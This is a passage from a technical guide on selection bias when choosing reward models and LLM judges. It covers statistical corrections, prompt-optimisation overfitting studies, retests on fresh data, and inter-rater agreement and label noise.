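Moving 100 labels from choosing to testing narrows the margin of error by 2.5 points but makes the adopted candidate one point worse on average. A team that mainly needs a good reward model should therefore use 200 labels for choosing and 100 for testing. A team that must defend its figure to a regulator might prefer the reverse. If the candidates are nearly equal, careful choosing gains little, so the team could pick the cheapest one and use all 300 labels to test it.

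### Nested cross-validation

Cross-validation lets the team use every label both to choose a candidate and to score the winner, though never both in the same split. The team could divide its pairs into ten groups of 30. It sets one group aside, finds the best candidate on the other 270 pairs and scores that candidate on the 30. After doing this for every group, it averages the ten results. If the team also fits its candidates on these labels, it must refit them within each set of 270. That usually requires a second, inner round of cross-validation, which is why the method is called nested.

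Cawley and Talbot measured the effect of choosing the settings once on all the data and then cross-validating only the finished model. On all 13 benchmarks, this shortcut gave lower estimated error rates than choosing the settings again in every fold, even though the classifier had only two settings to tune. The difference ranged from 0.02 points to 1.19 points, and was largest on a breast-cancer benchmark where three competing algorithms were only 0.22 points apart in another of their comparisons.

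The method needs almost no extra computing for finished reward models, because the team already has all their verdicts. Candidates that still need training must each be trained many times. The result measures how well the procedure "choose the best of eight on 270 labels" works, not how good a particular reward model is. Different folds may pick different winners, and the candidate finally chosen on all 300 labels never gets an unbiased score of its own. The result's margin of error is also hard to calculate, because the folds share most of their data.

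*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) addresses the uncertainty with SIREN, which randomly splits the labels in half ten times, uses one half for choosing and the other for scoring, and averages the results. Within each split, it weights all the candidates according to their scores instead of picking a single winner, because a tiny change in the data can change which candidate wins. In simulations of near-ties, the intervals' coverage fell to 89.8% when picking a single winner and stayed between 93.7% and 96.0% with weights.

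However, the weights change what SIREN's estimate measures. In the main experiments, a candidate's weight is proportional to e raised to its agreement rate, and rates between 0 and 1 produce almost equal weights. The team's 77% candidate would get about 13% of the weight and its 68% candidate about 12%. The estimate would therefore be roughly the average of all eight candidates, which is of little use to a team that intends to deploy one. Giving better candidates much more weight is possible, but it brings back some of the instability.

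### Shrinking scores towards their mean

Other remedies keep all 300 labels for choosing and correct the winner's score afterwards. Shrinkage pulls every score towards the group's mean:

corrected rate = mean + h × (measured rate − mean)

The reliability h is the share of the variance in measured rates that comes from true differences between candidates. It ranges from 0, when the variance is all luck and every candidate is assigned the mean, to 1, when none of it is luck and the scores stay as they are.

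Suppose the team's eight candidates agreed with the experts on 231, 216, 214, 212, 210, 209, 208 and 204 pairs. The mean is 213, or 71%, and the variance of the eight rates is 7.4 squared percentage points. With 20% discordance, the candidates' own error contributes 1.83², or 3.3, of that variance. The remaining 4.1 reflects true differences between candidates, so h is 4.1 / 7.4 = 0.55. The winner's raw rate is 77%, 6 points above the mean, so its corrected rate is 71 + 0.55 × 6, or 74.3%.

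If the team wrongly treated the errors as unrelated, it would attribute 6.9 of the 7.4 to luck and shrink the winner's score to 71.4%. The answer depends heavily on the discordant shares, which is another reason to keep each candidate's result on every pair.

Shrinkage needs no extra labels, and it leaves the ranking unchanged when all candidates have the same error. But it assumes that the candidates' true rates follow a bell curve, and eight scores give only a rough estimate of h. In this example, seven candidates are close together and one stands apart, which fits a bell curve poorly, so shrinkage may remove part of a real lead. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* reports a related problem in which the bell-curve model overstated reliability when a few prompt rewrites were catastrophically bad.

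### Order statistics and resampling

The team can also use the formula for the expected maximum to correct the winner's score. They subtract the 2.6 points that luck would add on average if all eight candidates were equally good, which leaves 74.4%. This subtracts too much if the winner really is better, because 2.6 points is the most that luck would add on average.

McLatchie and Vehtari therefore first check whether the winner stands out. Their method, designed for statistical models compared by cross-validation, estimates the spread of the scores from the better half of the candidates. It then calculates how far the best of K equally good candidates would exceed a baseline by luck. If the winner's lead is below this threshold, the candidates are practically equivalent. With the team's median candidate as the baseline, the spread is 3.5 points and the threshold is 5.3, while the winner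 leads by 6.7.

The winner passes, but not convincingly, because its own score accounts for most of the spread. The method also assumes independent errors, and McLatchie and Vehtari's check on its assumptions needs at least ten candidates. The method's main advantage is speed, since it uses only existing scores, whereas nested cross-validation may require days of retraining.

Xu and colleagues resample the data to avoid assuming that errors are independent. Using their method, the team would draw 169 of the 300 pairs at random, with repeats allowed, keeping all eight verdicts on each pair together. They would then find the winner in this smaller sample and record how far its score there exceeds its score on the full 300. To get the amount to subtract, they would average this excess over thousands of draws and multiply by √(169/300) to allow for the smaller sample. The samples are smaller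 than the original because full-size resampling is unreliable when candidates are nearly tied.

In simulations modelled on a benchmark of 500 programming tasks, this reduced the winner's average inflation from 1.41 to 0.21 points. The typical error of the winner's score fell much less, from 1.97 to 1.55 points, because the correction removes the average bias and leaves most of the random error. It also lowers the score when there is nothing to correct, by an average of 0.18 points in the two-model example with the 10-point gap. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a simulation study of randomised experiments, similarly finds that correction is valuable near a tie, but that the uncorrected score is often more accurate when there is a clear winner.

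### The zoom correction

These corrections give a better single estimate, but the team also needs an interval that remains valid after it chooses a winner. The simplest way to get one is a Bonferroni correction, which widens the intervals until there is at least a 95% chance that all eight contain their candidates' true scores. The winner's interval is one of the eight, so it has at least the same chance, whichever candidate wins. Each candidate gets an eighth of the 5% error allowance, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 2.73. If every candidate has a standard error of 2.6 points, the margin grows from 5.1 to 7.1 points and the winner's interval runs from 69.9% to 84.1%.

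This is wasteful if some candidates never had a realistic chance of winning. *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (Zrnic and Fithian, 2024) proposes the zoom correction, which reduces the waste. To find the lower end of the interval, its simpler version starts with the weakest candidate. If that candidate trails the winner by more than four times the Bonferroni margin, the method drops it, deducts a small amount from the error allowance to cover the risk, and recalculates the margin for the rest. It repeats this until it reaches a candidate it can't drop. It finds the upper end in the same way but with twice the margin, so the upper end can be closer to the measured rate than the lower end.

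This changes nothing here, because the team's weakest candidate is 9 points behind the winner and the thresholds are 28 points for the lower end and 14 for the upper. If five of the eight had been 32 points behind, the method would have dropped them and the lower margin would have fallen from 7.1 to 6.3 points. The method is more useful for a long list with many very weak candidates than for a short list of plausible ones.

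The same calculation gives a set of candidates that contains the truly best one with 95% confidence. For the team, that set includes all eight candidates. Zrnic and Fithian also applied the method to Chatbot Arena, where it left six language models that might have the highest true win rate, compared with nine under a Bonferroni correction.

With the corrected interval, the team can use all 300 labels to choose a candidate and still report a margin of 7.1 points, which is narrower than the 8.5 points from 100 test labels. However, the corrected interval is valid only if the team tried exactly those eight candidates, while the interval from a test set is valid however many they tried.

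### Prompt edits, thresholds and checkpoints

It is easy to undercount the candidates. Suppose the team tries five wordings of the prompt for one judge, checks each against the 300 labels and enters only the best in the comparison. The list shows eight candidates, but the team has used the labels to choose among twelve. The count also grows if the team tries several pass marks for a rubric, or saves twenty checkpoints during training, and keeps the one with the highest agreement rate. Only choices influenced by the labels count, so picking a published reward model because it does well on someone else's benchmark doesn't inflate its score on the team's own pairs.

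Similar candidates inflate the best score less than different ones do. Twenty wordings of a prompt that disagree with each other on only 5% of pairs would inflate it by about 1.7 points, less than eight quite different candidates would.

The formulas apply only to prompt versions written before anyone looked at the labels. Teams usually write the next prompt after reading the last one's mistakes, and a new instruction may fix those pairs without helping on others. McLatchie and Vehtari show that bias that is negligible in a single choice can compound when each choice builds on the last.

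Keeping every edit that seems to help adds a further bias. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* considers an edit that lowers true performance by one standard error of the comparison. With 300 labels and 20% discordance, that is a 2.6-point drop in true agreement. On fresh labels, the edit would still look like an improvement about 16% of the time, with an average apparent gain of 1.4 points in those cases. When the team reuses the same labels, the current prompt's score may be partly due to luck, and later edits have to beat that score. This can protect the team from bad edits, but it can also make it reject good ones.

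Choosing between candidates on the test set biases the result in the same way. If the winner does poorly on 100 test labels and the team then tests the runner-up on the same labels, the better of the two results is inflated by up to 1.8 points on average. The team should therefore decide before the test what it will do if the result is poor.

### What the theory assumes

These calculations, like the standard errors they use, assume independent pairs from the team's field, so taking several pairs from one prompt increases the inflation. In the earlier example, 300 pairs, three from each of 100 prompts, were equivalent to about 188 independent pairs, which would raise the expected inflation from 2.6 to 3.3 points. The calculations also assume that the errors are roughly normal and similar in size for every candidate. This is reasonable for agreement rates between 68% and 77%, but not for a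 handful of safety pairs that almost every candidate gets right.

Even when the assumptions hold, the inflation is an average over many samples, so it can't be used to determine whether a particular winner was lucky. If all eight candidates were equally good and their errors had a correlation of 0.5, about one winner in nine would score below its true rate. Subtracting 2.6 points from such a winner's score would make the estimate worse.

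The theory also assumes that the experts' choices are correct. If the experts tend to favour longer answers, sharing that tendency will raise a candidate's measured accuracy and its chance of being chosen.

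## Experiments that retest a chosen candidate on fresh data

If the theory is right, a chosen candidate's score should usually fall when it is retested on labels that weren't used to choose it. A single retest is a weak check of this. Suppose the team's winner, which scored 77% on the 300 pairs, truly agrees with the experts 74.4% of the time, as one of the earlier corrections suggested. It would still have more than a one-in-four chance of scoring 77% or higher on 90 fresh pairs. Repeating the selection many times or retesting on many more items can provide a stronger check.

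### Loops that rewrite an instruction

The most thorough experiment of this kind is in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, by Litao Hu and Yutong Tang. They built a loop in which a language model improves its own instruction, starting from a single sentence such as "Classify the question." In each round the model sees the current instruction and four items it got wrong, and writes four new versions. The loop scores these on the same selection set in all 20 rounds and keeps the best one if it beats the current instruction. Hu and Tang then tested the final instruction on 600 held-out items.

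They pre-registered the main study, fixing the design and hypotheses in writing before the first run. The tasks were sorting questions into 50 types (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 types (Banking77), and solving school mathematics problems (GSM8K). The models were small, with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters. They ran each setting eight times at each selection set size. The four mistakes shown to the model came from a separate pool, so a larger selection set changed only the scoring.

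| Setting | Excess with 16 items | Excess with 64 | Excess with 256 | Real gain with 16 | Real gain with 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5B model | 17.3 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 13.7 | 24.2 |
| TREC, 7B model | 16.6 | 5.4 | 1.3 | 14.0 | 20.4 |
| Banking77, 1.5B model | 13.2 | 5.3 | 2.7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| GSM8K, 1.5B model | 19.6 | 12.2 | 4.9 | 1.5 | 3.1 |

The excess is the final selection score minus held-out accuracy, and the real gain is the improvement in held-out accuracy since the first instruction, both in percentage points. The excess was 13 to 20 points with 16 selection items and 1 to 5 points with 256. This drop in the excess was statistically significant in every setting except Banking77 (p = 0.058). There, the 16-item loops raised their selection scores by 12.5 points while held-out accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

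Most rewrites made the instruction worse. In separate runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on held-out items, and only 4 to 39% of those written after the first round improved on the current instruction. A loop that tests many bad rewrites on few items has many chances to keep one that scored well only through luck.

A team polishing a judge prompt usually starts from something better than one sentence. Hu and Tang therefore also tested a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction that already worked fairly well. With 16 items, the selection score rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, while held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points on TREC and rose by 0.2 on Banking77. With 256 items, the selection score rose by 6.0 points on TREC and 3.6 on Banking77, and held-out accuracy rose by 4.6 and 2.0. Hu and Tang added half of these runs after seeing the first results, so this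 evidence is more exploratory than the main study.

These loops tuned instructions for classification and mathematics, and none chose a reward model, so their results apply to reward models only by analogy. The analogy is closest for a prompted judge whose developer keeps rewriting the instructions after reading its mistakes, because the judge's agreement rate, like the scores in these loops, is the share of items it got right. The analogy is weaker for a single choice among eight finished candidates, where errors can't build up over rounds. Expert preferences are also less certain than the answers to school mathematics problems.

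### Two prompt optimisers

Developers often use an optimiser to write prompts. GEPA has a language model review the errors a prompt produces and write new versions of the prompt. It then returns the version that scores best on a validation set, which is its selection set. MIPROv2 writes a fixed pool of instructions at the start and searches among them.

In Hu and Tang's tests with 16 validation items, GEPA's validation score rose by 38.8 points on TREC, but the real gain was 19.2. On Banking77, the score rose by 18.8 points and the real gain was 1.2. When GEPA ran for longer, the overstatement on TREC grew to 26.5 points. With 256 items, GEPA's overstatement never exceeded 5 points. MIPROv2's overstatement fell from 5.5 points with 16 items to 0.7 with 256 on TREC, and from 6.6 to 2.4 on Banking77. These figures concern the scores that the optimisers use to select prompts, so they don't undermine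 GEPA's published results, which come from separate test sets.

A larger validation set raised MIPROv2's real gain on TREC from 5.8 to 11.4 points, but GEPA's real gains were about the same at every size. GEPA had a fixed budget of evaluations, so a small validation set let it try about ten times as many prompts. The extra search apparently made up for the noisier scores, even though it made the final validation score far too high.

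### Stricter rules for accepting a change

Hu and Tang tried three stricter rules for accepting changes. The first required the new instruction to pass McNemar's test at the 5% level. The second chose the best version on half of the selection set and kept it only if it also won on the other half. The third was a Bayesian rule that used a pilot run to estimate how often rewrites help.

None of the alternative rules beat the simple keep-if-better rule over whole runs. With 16 items, the Bayesian rule finished 2.1 points lower on average and the two-halves rule 1.6 points lower, though neither difference was statistically significant. On TREC, runs using McNemar's test missed 7.4 points of real gain with the small model and 12.3 with the larger one. In eight runs with the small model, McNemar's test accepted two changes, while keep-if-better accepted 22.

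The rules did help with single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average keep-if-better decision lowered held-out accuracy by 0.47 points. The Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted changes in 8% of decisions instead of 44%. This advantage may have disappeared in whole runs because a current instruction that scored well by luck is already hard to beat when the same items are reused. Hu and Tang found patterns consistent with this explanation but did not isolate the cause.

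### A small audit set

A more successful remedy was to leave the loop unchanged and measure its result separately. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the current one on 64 items not used in selection. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of what a 16-item loop already uses. Across 151 such loops, the selection scores had overstated the gain by 10.8 points on average, with a root-mean-square error of 15.5 points. This separate check removed the average bias and cut the root-mean-square error to 5.7 points, which is still nearly as large as the average real gain of 6.2 points.

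Shrinkage also removed most of the average bias but left a typical error of 10.7 points. It corrected too much on TREC, where the early gains were large and real, and too little on the other tasks.

In loops with 256 selection items, the selection score was typically off by 4.7 points and the 64-item audit by 6.7. A small test set can therefore give a less accurate score than a large selection set, even though the test score is as likely to be too low as too high.

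### Observed and predicted inflation

In theory, quadrupling the selection set should halve the inflation from a single choice if luck accounts for most of the differences between scores, and cut it to as little as a quarter if true differences dominate. Averaged over the four settings in the table, the excess was 16.7 points with 16 items, 7.7 with 64 and 2.6 with 256. It fell by factors of 2.2 and then 3.0, which fits the prediction, although these loops made many choices on the same items and the theory covers only one.

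Hu and Tang made a more direct comparison using the changes that loops accepted in the first round, before reusing any items. They predicted the overstatement from pilot data and the disagreements between candidates.

| Selection items | Predicted overstatement | Observed overstatement | Accepted changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9.0 points | 9.1 points | 21 |
| 64 | 3.8 points | 3.2 points | 27 |
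| 256 | 1.3 points | 0.1 points | 24 |

Predicted and observed overstatement agree well on average, but not in individual settings. With 16 items, the observed overstatement on Banking77 was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, and on TREC with the small model it was 1.9 against 5.9. These two observed figures are averages over only four and six accepted changes, respectively. The theory predicted too much overstatement in later rounds and too little for GEPA, where observed values were 1.1 to 1.9 times the prediction wherever the overstatement was large. The 2.6 points calculated for the team's winner is therefore a reasonable guide to the size of its overstatement, but the right correction could easily be half or twice that.

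### A judge prompt tuned on 540 labels

There is less direct evidence on model judges, but one study comes close to the team's situation. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) needed a judge to rate from 1 to 5 how faithfully a generated text reported a set of facts. They labelled 540 texts themselves and revised the judge's prompt until the scores from one model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, followed the labels more closely. They then froze the prompt, labelled another 108 texts, and ran five judges with it on both samples.

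| Judge | Weighted kappa, 540 texts | Weighted kappa, 108 texts | Exact agreement, 540 texts | Exact agreement, 108 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.776 | 0.755 | 67.6% | 70.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, high reasoning | 0.744 | 0.739 | 66.7% | 69.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 0.712 | 0.711 | 65.7% | 71.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, low reasoning | 0.700 | 0.750 | 65.4% | 71.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.555 | 0.350 | 54.8% | 48.1% |

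Weighted kappa measures agreement beyond chance and counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. DeepSeek's fell from 0.555 to 0.350, while Kimi's stayed at 0.71.

On exact agreement alone, DeepSeek's fall could easily be noise. Its agreement fell by 6.7 points, but because 108 labels are few, the 95% margin on a difference between samples of these sizes is about 10 points.

The margin on the fall in kappa is harder to calculate without the individual scores, but two rough estimates are possible. Treating weighted kappa like an ordinary correlation gives a margin of about 0.18. The other estimate uses resampling results from *SPEAR* (Lu, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which found a margin of about 0.17 on a judge's ordinary kappa with about 130 labels. Scaling that to these two samples gives a margin of about 0.20 on the difference. The actual fall of 0.205 is just outside both margins,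 so chance alone would produce a change this large roughly 2 to 5% of the time.

Luck is a less likely explanation because all five judges should have scored lower if the 108 texts had been unusually hard, but the other four improved their exact agreement by 3 to 6 points. Randomness in DeepSeek's output also explains little of the fall, since running the same prompt twice changed its kappa by only 0.024. The most likely explanation is that the revisions corrected DeepSeek's particular mistakes on the 540 texts and did not carry over to new texts. The true fall could be anywhere from close to zero to about 0.4.

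The choice of judge affected the study's findings. Kochelka and colleagues tested whether models report facts less faithfully when the facts contradict what the models have learned. The measured drop in faithfulness was 0.177 points on the five-point scale with DeepSeek as the judge and 0.049 with Kimi.

Lu and colleagues found a steeper fall for a judge used with a hiring assistant at LinkedIn. They tuned its prompt with their own optimiser, using half of about 130 labelled rows for development and the other half for testing. Kappa was 0.820 on the development half and 0.377 on the test half. The margin on a difference between two sets of 65 is roughly 0.34, so noise alone is unlikely to explain the fall. A prompt tuned by GEPA scored 0.691 on the same test half, so the rows were not unusually hard. This was the worst result among the three judges they checked this way. On the other two,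 their optimiser's prompts had the best test scores.

Other specialist retests are too small to reveal such problems. In *WER is Unaware*, Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025) tuned a judge to rate how badly speech-recognition errors distort what a patient said. They kept 50 of their 298 clinician-labelled examples for testing. The judge was 90% accurate on those 50, with a Wilson interval from 79% to 96%. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) describes a judge tuned on 20 labelled samples and checked on 10.

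### Checkpoints chosen on 36 questions

The same problem arises when a developer chooses among training checkpoints. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a question-answering model whose checkpoints were first compared on about 36 questions per dataset. The best scores were 66.7% on TriviaQA and 41.7% on Natural Questions. On 500 questions per dataset, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%, about 11 and 7 points lower. Some neighbouring checkpoints also swapped ranks, but the best training method stayed the same.

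With 36 questions, the standard error is about 8 points, so the falls were 1.3 and 0.8 standard errors. The theory predicts falls of these sizes for the best of seven and the best of three equally good checkpoints, respectively, if their errors are unrelated. This match is plausible because neighbouring checkpoints make many of the same mistakes, so a long list of them behaves like a shorter list of independent candidates. But two falls from one project can't confirm the theory, and either could be sampling noise.

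Part of the fall might also come from a change in procedure. Verma reports that two evaluations of the same model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave overall scores of 30.8% and 23.1%. Sampling error can't explain a gap that wide. Verma lists possible causes, including differences in the questions, the method of extracting answers and the state of the search tool. A retest isolates selection bias only if everything except the items stays the same.

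### What a retest from the same source can't reveal

Even a large, careful retest only shows how a candidate does on more data from the same source. The retest data can also overlap with the data used to choose or tune the candidate. Hu and Tang found 12 TREC questions that appeared word for word, under different item numbers, in both their held-out set and the pool that supplied the selection items. Removing them left the conclusions unchanged. Ellis and colleagues used 298 examples from only 42 conversations, so a test example can easily share a speaker and a topic with examples used for tuning.

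If the same raters label both sets, their habits and blind spots will affect the retest too. A quarter of the texts in the study by Kochelka and colleagues were in Upper Sorbian, a language none of the annotators spoke, so they relied on its similarity to Czech and Slovak. If they consistently misread some construction, a judge that misread it the same way would do well on both samples.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared judges with human raters in several languages and found that agreement varied more across languages than across judges. A team that picks the best of eight candidates on English pairs may therefore learn little about how well that candidate will work for patients who write in Hindi.

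The prompts and answers can change as well. In RLHF, a reward model scores only the training prompts and the answers that the current policy writes. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) warns that accuracy measured on other prompts and answers may therefore be misleading. Collecting new labels for old answers would not reveal this problem.

A retest also does not cover later edits to the judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), the judge's prompt included example verdicts. When most of these were acceptances, the judge accepted far more answers than people did. This inflated measured accuracy by 26.8 points on one benchmark, even though the answers had not changed. The paper recommends checking a judge against human judgments on every kind of data where it will be used.

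For the team, that means collecting some labels from each new hospital, user group or panel of experts. With a small batch, the team can reliably detect only a large change. With 50 new pairs, it would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 77% to about 60%, even if it knew the original rate exactly.

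## Studies in which several people label the same answers

Several people have to label the same answers independently to show how far a reward model's score depends on which experts the team hired. A retest with the same experts can't show this. The labelers' agreement with one another also helps interpret the team's 77%, which would be impressive if two experts in the field agreed on 70% of pairs but poor if they agreed on 95%.

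### Agreement beyond chance

Even raters who labelled at random would agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, working out the chance agreement from how often each of two raters uses each label:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

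alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

The expected disagreement is how often two labels drawn at random from all the raters' pooled labels would differ. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing labels. On a graded scale, it can give more weight to a gap between 1 and 5 than to a gap between 1 and 2.

The intraclass correlation, which applies to numerical scores, is the share of the variance in individual scores that comes from differences between the answers. The rest comes from some raters being stricter than others and from unexplained variation.

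The table gives three hypothetical cases in which two experts accept or reject 100 answers. For the intraclass correlation, an acceptance counts as 1 and a rejection as 0.

| Case | Both accept | Only first accepts | Only second accepts | Both reject | Raw agreement | Kappa | Alpha | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the answers are good | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 | 90% | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
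| Most answers are good | 85 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 90% | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Second expert is stricter | 50 | 40 | 0 | 10 | 60% | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The experts agree on 90 answers in each of the first two cases, but kappa falls from 0.80 to 0.44. In the second case, each expert accepts 90% of answers, so they would agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% by chance. Their actual agreement is 8 points above chance out of a possible 18, which gives a kappa of 8/18 = 0.44. Kappa can be low despite high raw agreement when nearly all the answers should get the same label. In the third case, alpha is lower than the other two measures because it pools the labels as if the raters were interchangeable.

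The same effect appears in real data. Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, had ten physicians mark language models' answers to 200 German exam questions as correct or incorrect. Two physicians agreed on 89.1% of the answers from Gemma 3 4B and 82.9% of the answers from Gemma 3 27B. Yet kappa was lower for the 4B model, at 0.618 against 0.656. Only 13.6% of the 4B model's answers were correct, so the physicians would often have agreed by chance.

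For preference pairs shown in random order, correcting for chance agreement adds little information. Each position wins about half the time, so chance agreement is 50% and kappa is twice the agreement rate minus 1. The team's 77% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.54.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three psychiatrists to score 360 answers that four language models gave to invented mental-health prompts. The psychiatrists scored each answer from 1 to 5 on eight qualities, including correctness, empathy and the severity of potential harm. They used a detailed rubric and first attended a 90-minute session to calibrate their scores. Even so, the intraclass correlation of their individual scores ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities. Under the guidelines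 the researchers followed, anything below 0.40 is poor.

Averaging several raters' scores helps if their differences are noise. If individual scores have an intraclass correlation of r, the average of k raters has a reliability of:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Across all eight qualities, r was 0.27, which gives a reliability of 0.53 for the average of the three psychiatrists' ratings. Reaching 0.75, the threshold for "excellent" in the guidelines, would take nine psychiatrists.

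The psychiatrists disagreed most about answers to people with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts, where their scores lay an average of 0.60 points from their mean, compared with 0.46 for answers about attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). The difference in disagreement between answers about suicidal thoughts and those about ADHD was statistically significant but could be as small as 0.02 points.

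Agreement was worst on "boundaries", meaning how clearly an answer stated the limits of what an AI can do. Alpha was −0.20, which Jafari and colleagues took to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low. A simpler explanation is that some psychiatrists were stricter than others. If one rater gave every answer a 4, another a 3 and a third a 2, alpha would be about −0.5, although they would never disagree about which of two answers was better. One psychiatrist nearly did this, giving 332 of the 360 answers a 2. The intraclass correlation was also slightly positive, at 0.09, which doesn't fit with raters scoring in opposite directions.

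Interviews showed that the psychiatrist who gave so many 2s reserved high marks for answers that explicitly reminded users they were talking to an AI. A colleague was satisfied if the answer didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that each psychiatrist applied a coherent clinical philosophy. One put avoiding harm first, another cared most about keeping the person engaged, and the third stressed cultural context. But the interviews took place after the scoring, and people can explain inconsistent scores coherently in hindsight. Having each psychiatrist score some answers twice would be a stronger test. Still, carelessness is unlikely to explain 332 identical scores, so at least the dispute over boundaries seems to come from different standards.

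The low correlations don't show how well these psychiatrists would agree on preference pairs, because two raters can prefer the same answer even if one rates more strictly than the other.

### The rater ceiling

The three physicians in *ClinAlign* labelled preference pairs, which gives a direct measure of agreement. They were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the other 44.8%. In a two-to-one split, only one of the three pairs of physicians agrees, so two physicians agree on average on 55.2% + 44.8%/3, or 70.1%, of preference pairs. For a choice between two answers, that would make kappa about 0.40. The paper reports 0.47, perhaps because physicians could also declare a tie.

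The pairs already had labels from ordinary users. The physicians agreed with those labels 60 to 64% of the time, about 6 to 10 percentage points below their rate of agreement with each other.

A reward model that agreed with single physicians on 77% of such pairs would match them more often than a second physician does. This is possible because the model can learn what most physicians prefer, while each physician has personal quirks. Suppose that on every pair, a share m of all physicians prefers the more popular answer. Two physicians then agree with probability m² + (1 − m)², which is 70.1% when m is about 82%. A model that always picked the more popular answer would match a single physician on about 82% of pairs, and no model could do better. If some pairs are clearer than others but physicians still agree with each other 70.1% of the time, the limit is lower. It falls to 70% if physicians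 are unanimous on some pairs and evenly divided on all the others.

The rater ceiling is how often a typical human agrees with the same reference labels. It is easy to overestimate when the reference is a majority vote that includes the rater's own vote. This is the case in ClinAlign, where a physician matches the majority of the three on 85.1% of pairs. Three people labelling pairs at random would each match their majority 75% of the time.

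*TASTE* (Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) overestimates the ceiling in this way. Two panels of five professional designers compared images from four models on criteria such as typography and colour harmony. The designers split 5–0 on 17.3% of pairs, 4–1 on 36.1% and 3–2 on 46.6%. The paper puts the ceiling at 74.1%, counting each designer's own vote in the majority. The table shows the ceiling recalculated from these splits.

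| Comparison | ClinAlign, 3 physicians | TASTE, 5 designers |
|---|---|---|
| One rater against the majority, own vote included | 85.1% | 74.1% |
| The same for raters tossing coins | 75.0% | 68.8% |
| One rater against the others, with a tie counting as half | 70.1% | 60.2% |
| One rater against one other | 70.1% | 57.6% |

Zhu and colleagues tested nine ready-made scorers and judges, and the best matched the designers' majority on 54.3% of pairs. A small network they trained on the designers' votes reached 61.1%. They concluded that the network was still 13 points short of a human, but it was about level with the corrected ceiling, which leaves each designer's own vote out of the majority.

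The network still has room to improve, since it picked the designers' choice on only 65.3% of the pairs where all five agreed. The 61.1% may be slightly inflated because it is the best validation score among several versions of the network.

Philipp and colleagues calculated the ceiling correctly, by comparing each physician with the majority of the other nine. The average physician matched that majority on 88.3% of answers, with a kappa of 0.709. The best of nine judges, Gemini 3 Flash, matched the majority of all ten physicians on 87.8%, with a kappa of 0.694. These physicians agreed with each other more than ClinAlign's did, probably because they had a reference answer to check against and could abstain outside their expertise. When the same ten rated the questions' difficulty, alpha was only 0.208. A ceiling measured on one task therefore may not hold for another, even with the same experts.

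### Random errors in the labels

Suppose that every pair has one right answer, that a share f of the labels is wrong, and that these errors are unrelated to the reward model's mistakes. The model agrees with a label when both are right or both are wrong. If its true accuracy is p, then:

measured agreement = p(1 − f) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − 2f)

With 20% of labels wrong, a model that is right 90% of the time appears right 74% of the time, and one that is right 80% of the time appears right 68% of the time. A perfect model would score 80%.

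The errors shrink the gap between the two models from 10 points to 6. They don't change the share of discordant pairs, because whether two models pick the same answer doesn't depend on the label. With 20% discordance, the earlier sample-size formula requires about 150 pairs with perfect labels and 430 with these labels. If the team tested the two models on separate sets of pairs, it would need more than four times as many.

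An error rate of 20% is plausible for a specialist field. If there were always one right answer and ClinAlign's physicians made mistakes independently, their 70.1% agreement would imply that each was wrong about 18% of the time.

It is tempting to run the formula backwards and recover the true accuracy:

p = (measured agreement − f) / (1 − 2f)

The correction raises the team's 77% to 84% if a tenth of the labels are wrong and to 95% if a fifth are, so the team would need to know the error rate quite precisely to learn anything useful from it. It also widens the margin of error, from 4.8 to 7.9 points when a fifth of the labels are wrong.

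The assumption of unrelated errors is a bigger problem. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a classifier that matches 90% of labels when 90% of the labels are correct. The classifier could be perfect, or it could be right only 80% of the time and repeat every labelling mistake. If a fifth of the team's labels are wrong, a measured 77% is compatible with any true accuracy from 57%, if the reward model repeats all the experts' mistakes, to 97%, if it repeats none. It probably repeats some, since a long or confident answer can sway both people and models.

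### Differing standards

The correction is also misleading when experts disagree because they apply different standards. Suppose that two thirds of the experts in a field belong to one school and the rest to another, and that the schools prefer different answers on 30% of pairs. A reward model that always follows the larger school would match a randomly chosen expert on 90% of pairs, and two random experts would agree on 87%. If the team treated the disagreement as random error, the formula would put the model's accuracy at 97%, even though a third of the experts would object to its choice on 30% of pairs. Collecting more labels would make the 97% estimate more precise but would not fix this problem.

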